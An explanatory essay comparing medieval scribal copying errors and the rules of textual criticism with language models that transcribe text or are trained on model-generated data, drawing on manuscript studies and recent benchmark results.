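# Scribal copying errors and language models trained on model-generated text

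## What do hand copying and training on model text have in common?

Scribal copying is the reproduction of a text by hand from an earlier copy. It was the usual way of producing books in Europe until printing took over in the second half of the fifteenth century. Scribes made mistakes, and later scribes copied those mistakes in good faith. Textual criticism is the branch of scholarship that tries to find and undo such changes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a good deal of copying and rewriting too, and developers train new models partly on text that older models produced. Mistakes can then pass from one stage to the next, as they did from book to book. How similar the two processes are depends mainly on whether each stage passes on a particular text or only a set of habits and facts.

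### How a text travelled by hand

Most copyists worked by eye from an older manuscript, which editors call the *exemplar*, though some wrote from dictation. The new copy could then become the exemplar for another. Ancient and medieval works rarely survive in the author's own handwriting, so editors today nearly always have only copies of copies. Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), who built software to detect copying errors in Greek, note that most ancient Greek texts reached us through successive copies of manuscripts now lost.

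A text could pass through a long chain of hand copies. Iolanda Ventura traces one example, Lucretius's Latin poem *De rerum natura*, in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). Lucretius died around 55 BC. The earliest copy that scholars can infer came from Gaul in the fourth or fifth century AD. That copy and the next two in line are lost. Two manuscripts from Carolingian times, now in Leiden, are the oldest complete ones that survive. In 1417 the Italian scholar Poggio Bracciolini found a descendant of one of them in a remote library. That manuscript and Poggio's copy of it are also lost, but Poggio lent his copy to his friend Niccolò Niccoli, whose transcript survives in Florence. The first printed edition, of 1472 or 1473, belongs to this late branch.

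A *witness* is a surviving copy that gives evidence of a text. A *reading* is the wording a copy has at a given place. The *archetype* is the latest lost copy from which all the surviving copies descend. Roelli warns against confusing the archetype with the original, since it may be many centuries later and full of faults.

A satire by the Roman philosopher Seneca on the emperor Claudius, who died in AD 54, illustrates the distinction. It survives in three main manuscripts from the ninth to the twelfth centuries. In it, the god Janus complains that becoming a god used to be a great thing and is now a *Faba* mime, Roman slang for the lowest sort of theatre. All three manuscripts have *fama* or *famam* ("fame") where Seneca wrote *Fabam*. Paolo Chiesa, in the same handbook, concludes that the wrong word was already in the archetype. A gap in the story between chapters 7 and 8, which no editor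 can fill, was apparently there too. The gap is better evidence of a shared source, since three copyists might each have misread the same forgotten slang.

The classics blogger Kiwi Hellenist (2022) stresses that a new copy was meant to be faithful and that scribes took pains to correct the errors they saw. Still, van Baalen, in *Medieval Copying Gone Wrong?*, cautions against applying the modern idea of copying to the Middle Ages, because a human being always stood between the exemplar and the copy. Haverals and Kestemont (2022), in *From exemplar to copy*, compared two manuscripts of the medieval mystic Hadewijch, the second of which scholars believe was copied from the first. The manuscripts match closely in layout and content but differ in spelling and abbreviation. The later copyist's habits shift where the exemplar changes from one scribe's hand to another's, while a change of subject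 matter makes little or no difference. The copyist thus adopted some of the exemplar's habits and kept some of their own.

### How a language model learns and writes

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08.

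A program generates text by repeating this process. It draws a random number, uses it to pick a token according to the probabilities, adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This step is called *sampling*. If the program picks *all*, the list changes, and *the* now has a probability of 0.77. Each pick changes the probabilities for every later token, so the same opening can lead to a different text each time, much as two scribes copying the same exemplar would not produce identical copies.

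The probabilities come from training. Jurafsky and Martin explain the first and largest stage, *pretraining*, with a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised, in which a player guesses a hidden text word by word and learns the right answer after each miss. In pretraining, the model guesses its way through an enormous amount of text, and after each miss the training program adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers inside it, to make the right token likelier. Developers then train the model in three shorter stages, first on instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, and finally on problems whose answers a program can check.

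Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 37 tokens per parameter. That is far too much text for the model to store. It can recite some passages that occur often in the training text, but it mostly retains which words tend to follow which, how often, and facts that helped it predict the next word, such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

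### How model output gets back into training data

Language models can train on model-generated text by accident, through the web. Open models train mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, each with billions of pages. According to Communications of the ACM, people have been posting chatbot text online since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and developers scrape some of it when they collect data for the next model.

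For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026) ran an AI-text detector over English pages from Common Crawl. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among the pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. According to Pew's methodology statement, Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35% for newly published websites, using a different method and archive. Detectors make mistakes, but one rough check is that this one flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, when hardly any AI text can have been online, compared with more than 9% in early 2026. AI text is less common on .edu and .gov sites, at about 1%.

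These figures describe the web, not training sets, which developers filter for duplicates and poor quality. People filter too, since they don't post everything a chatbot gives them. The figures also include pages a person wrote and a model then heavily edited.

Developers also train models on model-generated text deliberately. Researchers at Epoch AI have predicted that developers will run out of new human text between 2026 and 2032, and in 2024 Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, favoured training new systems on the output of old ones. Such *synthetic text* usually goes through some selection. Yunzhen Feng of New York University, for example, has tried having a model score its own output so that the weakest can be discarded. A model can also influence training without supplying the text. In the training stage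 that uses pairs of responses, a model may judge which response is better.

### Two kinds of chain

A model can take the copyist's place in two ways. In a *rewriting chain*, someone asks a model to rewrite a text, then to rewrite the result, and so on. The model's parameters stay the same and only the text changes. In a *training chain*, a developer trains each new model wholly or partly on text sampled from the previous one. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran a training chain for nine generations after a first model trained on human writing. They called the resulting loss of quality and variety *model collapse*.

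The rewriting chain closely resembles hand copying. Each version has one exemplar, and a reader can compare the two place by place. Later steps can't recover what one step drops unless somebody goes back to an earlier version. Suppose a model put Janus's complaint into plain English and wrote "farce" for the *Faba* mime. The next rewrite would start from "farce", and nothing on the page would suggest that an earlier version had a stranger word. The main difference is in the instructions. Scribes were supposed to reproduce a text, whereas most people who give one to a chatbot want it improved, so a change that an editor would count as an error may be what the user asked for.

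A model trained on pages sampled from another model learns how often words occur, what tends to follow them, and which statements about the world recur. Unlike a scribe, it doesn't produce a new version of any particular page. If the first model's pages repeatedly give the wrong date for a battle, the second may well give the wrong date too, much as a scribe inherits a mistake from the manuscript he is copying. But a word can also disappear from one model to the next without being miscopied, because a finite sample happened not to contain it.

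Both copyists and language models can also draw on mixed sources. Editors call it *contamination* when a copyist combined readings from more than one exemplar, and they regard it as a serious nuisance because it makes it harder to trace which manuscripts descend from which. Mixture is normal in training. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that scraped model text is added to the human text in the pool and does not replace it.

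The closest manuscript parallel to a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, is probably the schooling of scribes, not any single act of copying. What people read shaped the Latin they wrote. Gerd Haverling notes in Roelli's handbook that some manuscripts of Caesar have spellings typical of the Merovingian period, the seventh and early eighth centuries, when few copyists knew the classical standard. After Charlemagne's school reforms, around 800, copyists instead began to "improve" the grammar of late antique texts. Each generation presumably learned its Latin partly from books that earlier copyists had altered.

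### Why a scribe and not a photocopier

Researchers have tended to compare model collapse to repeated copying on an office machine. In the University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn*, Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of the 2024 study, likened it to photocopying a photocopy. In Freethink's *“Model collapse” threatens to kill progress on generative AIs*, Ilia Shumailov compared it to scanning a printout of a scan.

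Hand copying and training on model text both resemble repeated photocopying in that small faults accumulate until the original is lost. But a photocopier is as likely to leave a speck of toner on a common word as on a rare one, and readers can see the speck. Scribes and language models both draw on knowledge of the language, so their errors tend to read well. One copyist, for example, replaced a piece of obsolete slang with the everyday word *famam*. The same knowledge lets them repair damaged words, which a photocopier can't do, but readers can't tell wrong repairs from correct ones by how well they read.

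Papernot says that models trained on model output overrepresent probable events and underrepresent rare ones because "you only listen to the majority". This account fits a scribe better than a photocopier, which has no such preference. Every's essay *How to Keep Your Writing Weird in the Age of AI* (2025) directly compares AI to a scribe, calling it "our era's timid scribe". In the essay's example, LinkedIn's writing tool suggested changing a statement that most subscribers "don't know" what they are paying for to say that they "may not be fully aware" of it. This is one writer's anecdote, but we could expect a system built to predict the usual next word to err in that direction.

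Scribes also wrote nonsense. The oldest of the three Seneca manuscripts has *missurus fratrae sonante*, which means nothing, where the other two correctly have *missurus erat resonante*. Scanning errors reach language models too. Burns, in *Is Agentic Philology an Oxymoron?*, estimates that the Latin text in training collections contains billions of them, so some Latin sentences must have gone through scribes, printers and a scanner before any model trained on them. A copyist can notice gibberish but has no reason to question a plausible error.

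Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) set out part of the correspondence term by term in *Stemma*. Their method, which tests whether one model derives from another, is named after the *stemma*, the family tree that editors draw of the copies of a text. They treat models as witnesses and a model's answer to a multiple-choice question as a reading. They also count further training on human text and the merging of two models as derivation, so the term covers more than a training chain. Pairings without a citation in the table below are inferences from how the two processes work.

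| Hand copying | Rewriting chain | Training chain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The text that a person first wrote | **Weak:** human writing in general, with no single text behind it |
| Exemplar | The version given to the model | **Weak:** the whole training set, from many sources |
| Copyist | The model, as in the Every essay | **Weak:** the model, plus the people who select its training text |
| Witness | Any version that survives | A model that can still answer questions (Zhang and colleagues) |
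| Reading | The wording of one version at one place | A model's answer to one fixed question (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Archetype | The latest lost version behind all the surviving ones | **Weak:** a shared ancestor model, seldom the only source |
| Contamination | A version that combines several earlier ones | **Weak:** mixed training data, which is the rule and not the exception |

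## What mistakes do copyists make, and when is the stranger reading the original?

To copy a page by hand, a copyist repeats the same few steps hundreds of times: read a few words of the exemplar, remember them, say them inwardly, write them down and look back to find the place again. Each step has its typical mistakes, and many of these are much more likely in one direction than the other. When two copies differ, this helps an editor judge which wording is older. If wording A would often turn into B but B would rarely turn into A, A is probably older.

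Copyists differed in how much text they copied at a time. In the 1960s Ernest Colwell studied three early papyrus copies of parts of the New Testament, known as P45, P66 and P75. *The Habits of New Testament Copyists* (Head, 2004) reports his conclusion that the copyist of P75 worked letter by letter, the copyist of P66 syllable by syllable, and the copyist of P45 by phrases and clauses. Their mistakes differ accordingly. P66 has a lot of nonsense, whereas the copyist of P45 cared about the meaning and tended to shorten the wording.

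### Where in the cycle mistakes arise

Copyists misread letters that look alike, as *c* and *e* can, most often when the exemplar is in a script they seldom see. Aidan Conti writes in Roelli's handbook that in 1577 the scholar Joseph Scaliger used the pattern of errors in the surviving copies of the Roman poet Catullus to work out what kind of script their lost archetype was in.

Copyists hold words in memory as they write, and they tend to replace an unusual word or phrase with a more familiar one, an error called *trivialisation*. In a ninth-century copy of an anonymous Latin homily, a speaker says "uidit me ignea rumphea", "the fiery sword saw me". A twelfth-century copy has "uidit me ignis rubens", "the red fire saw me". *Rumphea* is a rare word for a double-edged sword, and *rubens* is ordinary Latin for "red". The homily is a translation from Greek, and the Greek has *rhomphaia*, the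 word that Latin borrowed as *rumphea*, which indicates that *rumphea* came first. Which words are familiar depends on what the copyist knows. In one manuscript of Petronius's first-century AD novel *Satyricon*, the goddess Athana has become *Sathana*.

Copyists sometimes replaced the text in front of them with all or part of a similar passage they knew well. Editors call this *harmonising*. Evangelical Textual Criticism, a blog by biblical scholars, gives an example from P46, an early papyrus of Paul's letters. Where Paul reports what Jesus said over the bread at the Last Supper, the copyist moved the wording closer to Matthew's account. The copyist of P45 harmonised one gospel with another eight times in readings that no other manuscript has.

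Copyists who sound out the text in their heads can confuse words that sound alike. Latin *b* and *v* came to sound so similar that copyists wrote *amabit* ("will love") for *amavit* ("loved"). In the parable of the vineyard in Matthew 20, labourers who have worked all day complain that the owner has made the latecomers equal "to us". One manuscript has "to you", which makes no sense as a complaint. The Greek words for "to us" and "to you", *hēmin* and *hymin*, sounded the same in later Greek. Copyists can also swap letters or syllables as they write, turning *modo* ("only") into *domo* ("from home").

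The most destructive mistakes tend to happen when the copyist looks back at the exemplar. In *eye-skip*, the copyist loses the place between two similar strings and drops or repeats the text between them. In one manuscript of the homily just mentioned, Judas comes to the chief priests "et dixit eis" ("and said to them"), gives a short speech, and after a march with swords and clubs "et dedit eis signum" ("and gave them a signal"). A copy in Salzburg goes straight from Judas's arrival to the signal, apparently because the copyist's eye jumped from *dixit eis* to *dedit eis*. The shortened version reads well, so nobody who had only the Salzburg copy would notice the omission.

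When a copyist's eye jumps backwards, the copyist writes something twice. A Latin manuscript in Paris has "desideravimus eum" ("we longed for him") twice in a row, and someone later struck out the repetition. Wallace and McGuire (2024) note in *Disturbing Dittographies* that doublings can run from one letter to several words. Copyists also make the reverse mistake and write a genuine repetition only once, as in *defendum* for *defendendum*.

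Notes in the margin could also change the text. Readers wrote explanations there, correctors wrote words that a copyist had left out, and the next copyist had to decide which was which. One manuscript of a sermon that the English churchman Wulfstan composed around 1014 has his own additions in the margin, and a later copy correctly includes some of his changes in the main text. But a reader's remark could enter the text the same way. *Simply Come Copying* (Farnes, 2019) cites a case in the gospel manuscript P75, where Ulrich Schmid judged that a reader had added some words, since they were in everyday handwriting rather than a book hand. If someone had later copied P75, those words could easily have become part of the gospel.

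### Counting mistakes when the exemplar is lost

Examples like these don't show how often each mistake happened. Ideally, a scholar would measure that by comparing each copy with its exemplar, but the exemplars are nearly always lost. Colwell instead studied *singular readings*, wording found in only one surviving manuscript. If many copies of a gospel survive and only one has a certain word at a certain place, its copyist probably introduced the word, because the author is unlikely to have written something that every other line of copying lost.

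Barbara Aland, an editor of the Greek New Testament, objected that singular readings cover only a small part of what a copyist did. A commenter in Evangelical Textual Criticism's *more difficult reading* (2009) reports that Aland also objected that lost manuscripts may have had the same wording, and dismisses this as an argument from silence. Aland preferred to compare each papyrus with a modern printed text. Wilson replied in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts* (2011) that editors had built that printed text using the same rules about copyists that such a study is supposed to test.

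Alan Farnes tried a more direct check, which he describes in Logos' *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits*. He identified 22 New Testament manuscripts whose exemplars survive and studied several of them. One is a sixteenth-century copy of John's gospel by Camillus Venetus, who added one word and left out seven over more than 4,000 words. Counting only singular readings, those found in no other manuscript, would have given Venetus an error rate less than half the real one. Part of the shortfall arises because a mistake is no longer singular if another copyist also made it, so it drops out of the count. The method should therefore undercount the mistakes that copyists make most naturally.

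With that caution, omissions still outnumber additions in the counts. Royse (2010), in *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri*, extended Colwell's method to six papyri and found 337 omissions and 130 additions. Wilson collected 4,200 singular readings from 33 New Testament chapters, leaving out routine spelling differences, and found 1,712 omissions and 1,088 additions. Omissions were more common in every part of the New Testament that Wilson sampled and in both early and later manuscripts, though the margin was smaller in the later ones.

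### Is the shorter reading older?

These figures contradict a rule that editors have used since the eighteenth century, to prefer the shorter of two readings. Johann Albrecht Bengel, who published a Greek New Testament in 1734, wrote that the shorter reading is often, if not always, the authentic one. Johann Jakob Griesbach made this the first of his fifteen rules in 1796, arguing that copyists were much more prone to add than to omit. According to Farnes, Royse pointed out that Griesbach cited no manuscript reading in support.

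Griesbach listed exceptions to his rule. For example, he preferred the longer reading where eye-skip could explain the shorter one, or where the missing words were small ones that a copyist could drop without noticing. Dirk Jongkind has defended him by arguing that most of Royse's omissions fall under these exceptions. Wilson answered that this concedes the point, because one- and two-word omissions make up 81% of the total and a rule is of little use if its exceptions cover most cases.

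Wilson's figures also allow a fairer test of what Griesbach meant. Eye-skip could explain 606 of the omissions, and 98 of the additions are doublings. Editors can often recognise both kinds of error, and excluding them leaves 1,106 omissions and 990 additions, which is close to even. For passages of three words or more, about 123 omissions and 127 additions remain. So where there is no sign of a slip of the eye, length is very little help in deciding which reading is older. Farnes reached a similar view by studying copies whose exemplars survive. The copyists he studied either lost words overall or broke even, and he recommends that editors ignore length altogether.

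The text of the New Testament grew over the centuries, even though copyists omitted words more often than they added them. Wilson attributes the growth to correction. In the sample from Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Bible, correctors fixed 56 of the 62 singular omissions but only 28 of the 36 additions, leaving six omissions and eight additions. One manuscript is weak evidence for a trend over a thousand years, but it shows how a text could grow this way.

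Wilson's book *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts* (2026), which has the same title as the article, expands the evidence to more than ten thousand readings. In an endorsement, the biblical scholar David Alan Black says the book confirms Royse's finding and calls the shorter-reading rule simply false.

### The harder-reading rule

Bengel and Griesbach also shared a better-known rule, to prefer the *harder reading* (in Latin *lectio difficilior*), the more unusual or difficult of two. The idea is much older. Probus, a Roman grammarian of the first century AD, favoured such readings in Virgil's *Aeneid*, and the second-century physician Galen trusted older and more difficult readings.

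According to the University of Helsinki's *Lectio difficilior, lectio potior*, Jean Le Clerc was the first to formulate the rule clearly, in his *Ars critica* of 1697. He wrote that if one reading is more obscure and the others are clearer, the obscure one is probably true and the others are explanatory notes. Le Clerc was thus describing one particular mechanism, in which a note gets into the text. Bengel's version, *proclivi scriptioni praestat ardua*, is more general and means roughly that the difficult reading is better than the easy one. Wilson notes that the scholar Eberhard Nestle saw it as a replacement for an earlier editor's list of 43 rules. This principle was also the second of Griesbach's fifteen rules.

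In some cases other evidence shows that the rule is right, as with the *rumphea* of the homily and a line of Catullus. The line comes from a poem that refers to a Greek poem by Callimachus. The Greek names the Chalybes, a people famous for ironworking, but the Latin manuscripts had the far more ordinary *celitum*, "of the gods", or *celerum*, "of the swift". Gerd Haverling explains in Roelli's handbook that the Italian scholar Politian restored the Chalybes from Callimachus in the fifteenth century. In both cases a copyist replaced a strange word with a well-known one, and a text in another language had kept the strange one.

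A difficult word can also leave traces even when no surviving copy has it. In the Old French *Life of Saint Alexis*, one mourner tells another that they should grieve together, "you for your" somebody and "I for my son". Most manuscripts have a word for "lord" here, which either breaks the metre or has the wrong grammatical form. One has "his son", which doesn't fit the sense. In 1872 Adolf Tobler proposed that the poet had written *per*, in the rare sense of "spouse". That would explain why copyists replaced it with different, easier words. The Italian scholar Gianfranco Contini later called this pattern *diffraction*. Tobler's word remains a conjecture, but several different and unsatisfactory easy readings are better evidence for a lost hard one than a single easy reading would be.

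### Wilson's test

All these are chosen examples. To find out whether copyists generally made texts easier, Wilson took the 2,279 singular readings in 11 of the 33 chapters and sorted them by their effect. He asked whether the new wording was nonsense, whether it made the meaning harder or easier, and, if the meaning stayed the same, whether the style became harsher or smoother. The remainder he classed as neutral. The table gives Wilson's results, together with how many of these readings a corrector later changed and a separate count of 750 readings that only a few copies share. (Wilson prints 676 neutral readings, but his chapter figures add up to 675.)

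| Effect of the change | In one copy only | Of these, corrected | In only a few copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 558 (24%) | 145 | 55 (7%) |
| Harder sense | 244 (11%) | 42 | 64 (9%) |
| Harsher style | 606 (27%) | 100 | 231 (31%) |
| Neutral | 675 (30%) | 41 | 301 (40%) |
| Smoother style | 188 (8%) | 18 | 95 (13%) |
| Easier sense | 8 (0.4%) | 0 | 4 (0.5%) |

Excluding those that produced nonsense, 850 changes made the text harder in sense or style and 196 made it easier. Only eight made the meaning easier, while 244 made it harder. Wilson found the same pattern in earlier studies. Copyists improved the sense in 5 of 1,014 singular readings in Colwell's study, 9 of 1,125 in Royse's, none of 77 in Head's and 4 of 322 in Juan Hernández's. The five results are not all independent, since Royse re-examined Colwell's three papyri, but improvements to the sense were rare in every study.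 Wilson concluded that copyists mostly damaged texts and seldom smoothed them, and that very little evidence supports the rule.

Defenders of the rule have replied that easier readings spread because they appeal to later copyists, while harder ones get corrected. In Evangelical Textual Criticism, Wilson called this circular, because it assumes that copyists try to improve the text, which is the point in dispute. But his later figures give the defenders some support. Correctors changed 26% of the nonsense and 17% of the harder readings, but only 9% of the easier ones. Nonsense makes up 24% of singular readings but only 7% of the readings that a few copies share, and the number of harder readings for each easier one falls from more than four to three. The defenders predict a shift in this direction, but it is not nearly large enough to make easier readings the majority.

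### The rule as a comparison of odds

The examples and the counts are compatible. Wilson counted all the changes that copyists made, whereas an editor compares two particular readings and asks, as Paolo Chiesa puts it, which was more likely to have changed into the other.

The editor can make this comparison most easily with Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising odds using evidence. The editor starts with the odds that the author wrote the first word rather than the second, then multiplies them by how many times likelier the surviving copies would be if the author had written the first word than if the author had written the second.

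Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author could have written either of two words at a certain place and was nine times more likely to write the common one. Copyists change the rare word to the common one with probability 0.02, and the common word to the rare one with probability 0.0005. Two copyists work separately from the author's own page. Copy A has the rare word and copy B has the common one.

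Imagine 10,000 places like this. The author wrote the rare word at 1,000 of them and the common word at 9,000.

- At the 1,000 places with the rare word, copyist A must have kept it (0.98) and copyist B must have replaced it (0.02). That happens about 20 times.
- At the 9,000 places with the common word, copyist A must have replaced it (0.0005) and copyist B must have kept it (0.9995). That happens about 4.5 times.

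The odds are therefore about 4.4 to 1 that the rare word is the original, a probability of a little over 80%. The author was nine times likelier to write the common word, but copyists are about forty times likelier to replace a rare word with a common one than the reverse. If the author had been fifty times likelier to write the common word, then given the same two copies, the common word would more probably be the original.

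Editors have names for both parts of this calculation. They call the author's habits *usus scribendi*. In a line of Lucan's epic on the Roman civil war, some manuscripts have *castra* ("camp") and others *signa* ("standards"), and editors usually print *castra* because Lucan often used the phrase with that word for pitching camp. The harder-reading rule deals with the copyists' habits. Marina Buzzoni, in Roelli's handbook, observes that the two criteria can conflict. In terms of odds, one factor is then above 1 and the other below it, and the outcome depends on whether their product is above 1. Nobody knows the numbers exactly, but an editor who prefers the harder reading in such a case is in effect claiming that copyists' preference for the familiar was strong enough to outweigh the evidence from the author's habits.

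### Why nonsense doesn't count as harder

The scholar Edward Hobbs, whom Farnes quotes, pointed out that an editor who always chose the harder reading would end up with an unintelligible text, and that one who always chose the shorter reading would end up with no text.

The rule of preferring the stranger reading only helps with readings that the copyist would have found strange but the author might well have written. The oldest Seneca manuscript has the gibberish *missurus fratrae sonante* where the other two have good Latin. Suppose that copyists who met this gibberish would repair it half the time, and that copyists who met the good Latin would turn it into this gibberish with a probability of 0.0005. If one copy has the gibberish and another has the good Latin, the copying probabilities alone favour the gibberish as the original by about 500 to 1 (0.5 × 0.5 against roughly 0.0005). But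 Seneca was perhaps a million times likelier to write the good Latin, so the combined odds favour it by about 2,000 to 1.

A slip that happens to make some sense is more dangerous than clear nonsense, which is easy to rule out. Biblical Archaeology Society quotes the Hebrew Bible scholar Emanuel Tov: "Often a scribal error creates a lectio difficilior", or harder reading. Wilson's 15 harder readings from Matthew 20, which he listed in Evangelical Textual Criticism, are of this kind. Three are missing words and seven are wrong pronouns, such as the labourers' "to you" for "to us". Another has a wrong ending that makes "called" feminine, as if only women were called. These are harder than the correct wording, but no competent editor would print them. They make up much of what Wilson counted, and he attributes the harsher style mainly to missing words. His counts are therefore a good reason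 not to trust a reading just because it is difficult. But the rule of preferring the harder reading depends on how often copyists replaced rare words with common ones, compared with the reverse. The counts don't settle that, because Wilson's categories don't separate such replacements from dropped words and wrong endings.

Such slips have misled editors. A Melville scholar praised the phrase "soiled fish of the sea" in an edition of the novel *White-Jacket* for its unexpected joining of cleanness and filth. The first edition has "coiled fish of the sea", which describes eels, so "soiled" was probably a misprint. Conti adds that a difficult reading can also arise in stages, when one copyist makes a slip and a later one repairs it wrongly. The result may look like deliberate and rather obscure writing.

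### Copyists who changed texts in the other direction

The rule also assumes that copyists preferred plainer language than authors did, which was not always true. Some medieval Latin works, such as the *Voyage of Saint Brendan*, are in clumsy or simple Latin, and learned copyists of the Carolingian period and the Renaissance sometimes rewrote them in a more refined style. In a text like that, the plainer reading may well be the older, because copyists replaced common words with rare ones more often than the rule assumes.

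It can also be hard to decide which reading was the difficult one. That depends on the copyist's background, about which scholars often know little, according to the University of Helsinki lexicon. In *Cædmon's Hymn*, a short Old English poem, some manuscripts have God create the world "for the children of men" and others "for the children of earth". A Latin version has the biblical phrase "children of men", and many editors follow it. In 1946 Charles Wrenn argued that "earth" is the harder reading, because "children of men" was a standard Christian formula that copyists would slip into. His argument is plausible, but it depends on what sounded normal to an Anglo-Saxon monk.

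Farnes was able to compare some manuscripts directly with the ones they were copied from, which is rarely possible. One of these originals, the fifth-century Codex Claromontanus, has Paul's letters in Greek and Latin. Copyists reproduced it at least twice, in the ninth and tenth centuries. They knew Latin well but very little Greek. In the passages Farnes checked, they neither added nor omitted any Greek words, and their errors in the Greek usually produced strings that weren't Greek words. In the Latin they made few nonsense errors but many substitutions, mostly replacing the old wording with that of the Vulgate, the Latin Bible they were used to. The same two people wrote both languages in the ninth-century copy, and their errors differed because they understood Latin far better than Greek.

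## Do language models replace unusual words with plausible ones when they copy?

Scribes often replaced an unusual word with one they knew. Language models sometimes do this too, though some do it much more often than others. These replacements are easier to study in models because researchers can write the original themselves and compare it with the copy letter by letter. Models can transcribe a picture of a page, much as a scribe copied by eye, or repeat text given to them directly. Plausible replacements occur in both cases, but when a model repeats text, the better-studied problem is that it loses its place.

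### Scrambled words on a clear page

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested transcription with a benchmark called FaithC4. They altered about 5% of the characters in each of 1,455 passages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, turned each passage into an image of a printed page, and asked 15 systems to transcribe it. Every altered character was clearly printed, and the correct answer was the altered text.

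Each page had three altered versions. One scrambled the letters inside some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Another swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and the third used random letters ("xkpmewqi"). An English page had about 600 words, of which about 44 were scrambled.

Two of the systems, Tesseract and docTR, are traditional character-recognition programs, which make little or no use of knowledge of the language. Eight are general vision-language models, meaning language models that also accept images. The other five are vision-language models that developers trained specially to read documents. On English pages, scrambling raised the word error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points for the traditional programs, by 0.6 to 3.4 points for the document models, and by up to 6.9 points for the general models. (The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra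 words as a percentage of the words on the page.)

Lee and colleagues then counted how many of the systems' errors on scrambled words gave the original, unscrambled word. The table has their results for ten of the systems.

| System | Kind | Scrambled words copied wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original word | Error rate on unaltered page | Error rate at untouched words on scrambled page |
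|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.7% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.8% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.6% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 3.5% | 2% | 1.70% | 2.32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General | 3.4% | 24% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 3.0% | 27% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 4.0% | 31% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
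| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 10.4% | 46% | 1.34% | 7.89% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Document | 2.0% | 54% | 0.36% | 1.66% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Document | 4.8% | 59% | 0.42% | 3.76% |

Multiplying the two middle columns of the table gives a rough estimate of the share of scrambled words each model restored. InternVL restored about 5 in 100, olmOCR about 3, and Qwen3.5-4B fewer than one. That is a small effect in a single copy, though it could add up if each copy became the exemplar for the next. Lee and colleagues sometimes write as if olmOCR had restored 59% of all scrambled words, but their own totals rule that out. If LightOnOCR had restored 54% of them, or about 24 words on each page, those words alone would have added almost 4 points to its error rate, but scrambling raised that rate by only 1.4 points.

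Scrambling some words on a page also led to mistakes in the others. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on unaltered pages, but on pages with scrambled words it got 2.93% of the untouched words wrong, about seven times the rate. Since most words on a page were untouched, most of the mistakes were in those words, about 16 per page compared with fewer than two in scrambled words. A model's score on unaltered pages doesn't predict this effect. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B did equally well on unaltered pages, but scrambling multiplied the error rate on untouched words by 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and by more than 6 for Qwen3.5-4B.

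To see which words a model restores, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, more than when it transcribed whole pages. It restored 8 to 10% of words of four to six letters, 3% of seven-letter words and none of the longer ones. These percentages are based on only 20 restored words, so the decline with length is fairly clear but the exact cut-off is not. The model never restored a word that had been replaced with random letters, presumably because "xkpmewqi" contains no clue to "standard".

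The model's internal calculations fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues compared the numbers the model computed for each scrambled word with those it computed for the original. Of the 20 words the model restored, 19 were among the quarter of words whose two sets of numbers were most alike. The model's other wrong answers were often prominent words from elsewhere on the page. For example, in an article about innovation, it read an altered "Leonardo" as "innovation".

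Telling a model not to correct the text only partly helped. Lee and colleagues told two models that the page might contain typos or scrambled words and that they should fix nothing. The extra errors due to scrambling fell from 2.0 to 1.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.5 to 1.0 for Qwen3.5-4B. But on unaltered pages, the warning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Models also do this with numbers. In *DiploMat* (2026), researchers assembled false equations from people's handwritten digits, such as 37 × 9 = 533 (the true answer is 333). A model that writes 333 might just have misread the 5, so the researchers estimated how often each model confuses such digits in ordinary reading. Most of the ten models wrote the true equation more often than misreading could explain. There was also some evidence that a model can read the false digit correctly in isolation and still replace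 it when writing out the whole equation.

In both tests the strange version was a mistake, so these models behaved like a scribe who corrects an error in the manuscript he is copying. In trivialisation, by contrast, scribes often replaced a rare word that the author had written with a more common one.

### How a model keeps its place

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings exactly. Some strings used only two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. Others were lists of 200 to 500 numbers that imitated measurements from physical experiments, many of them rising and falling in a regular pattern. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and they often copied longer ones correctly much less than half the time. One wrong symbol counted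 as failure, so a failed copy could still be mostly correct.

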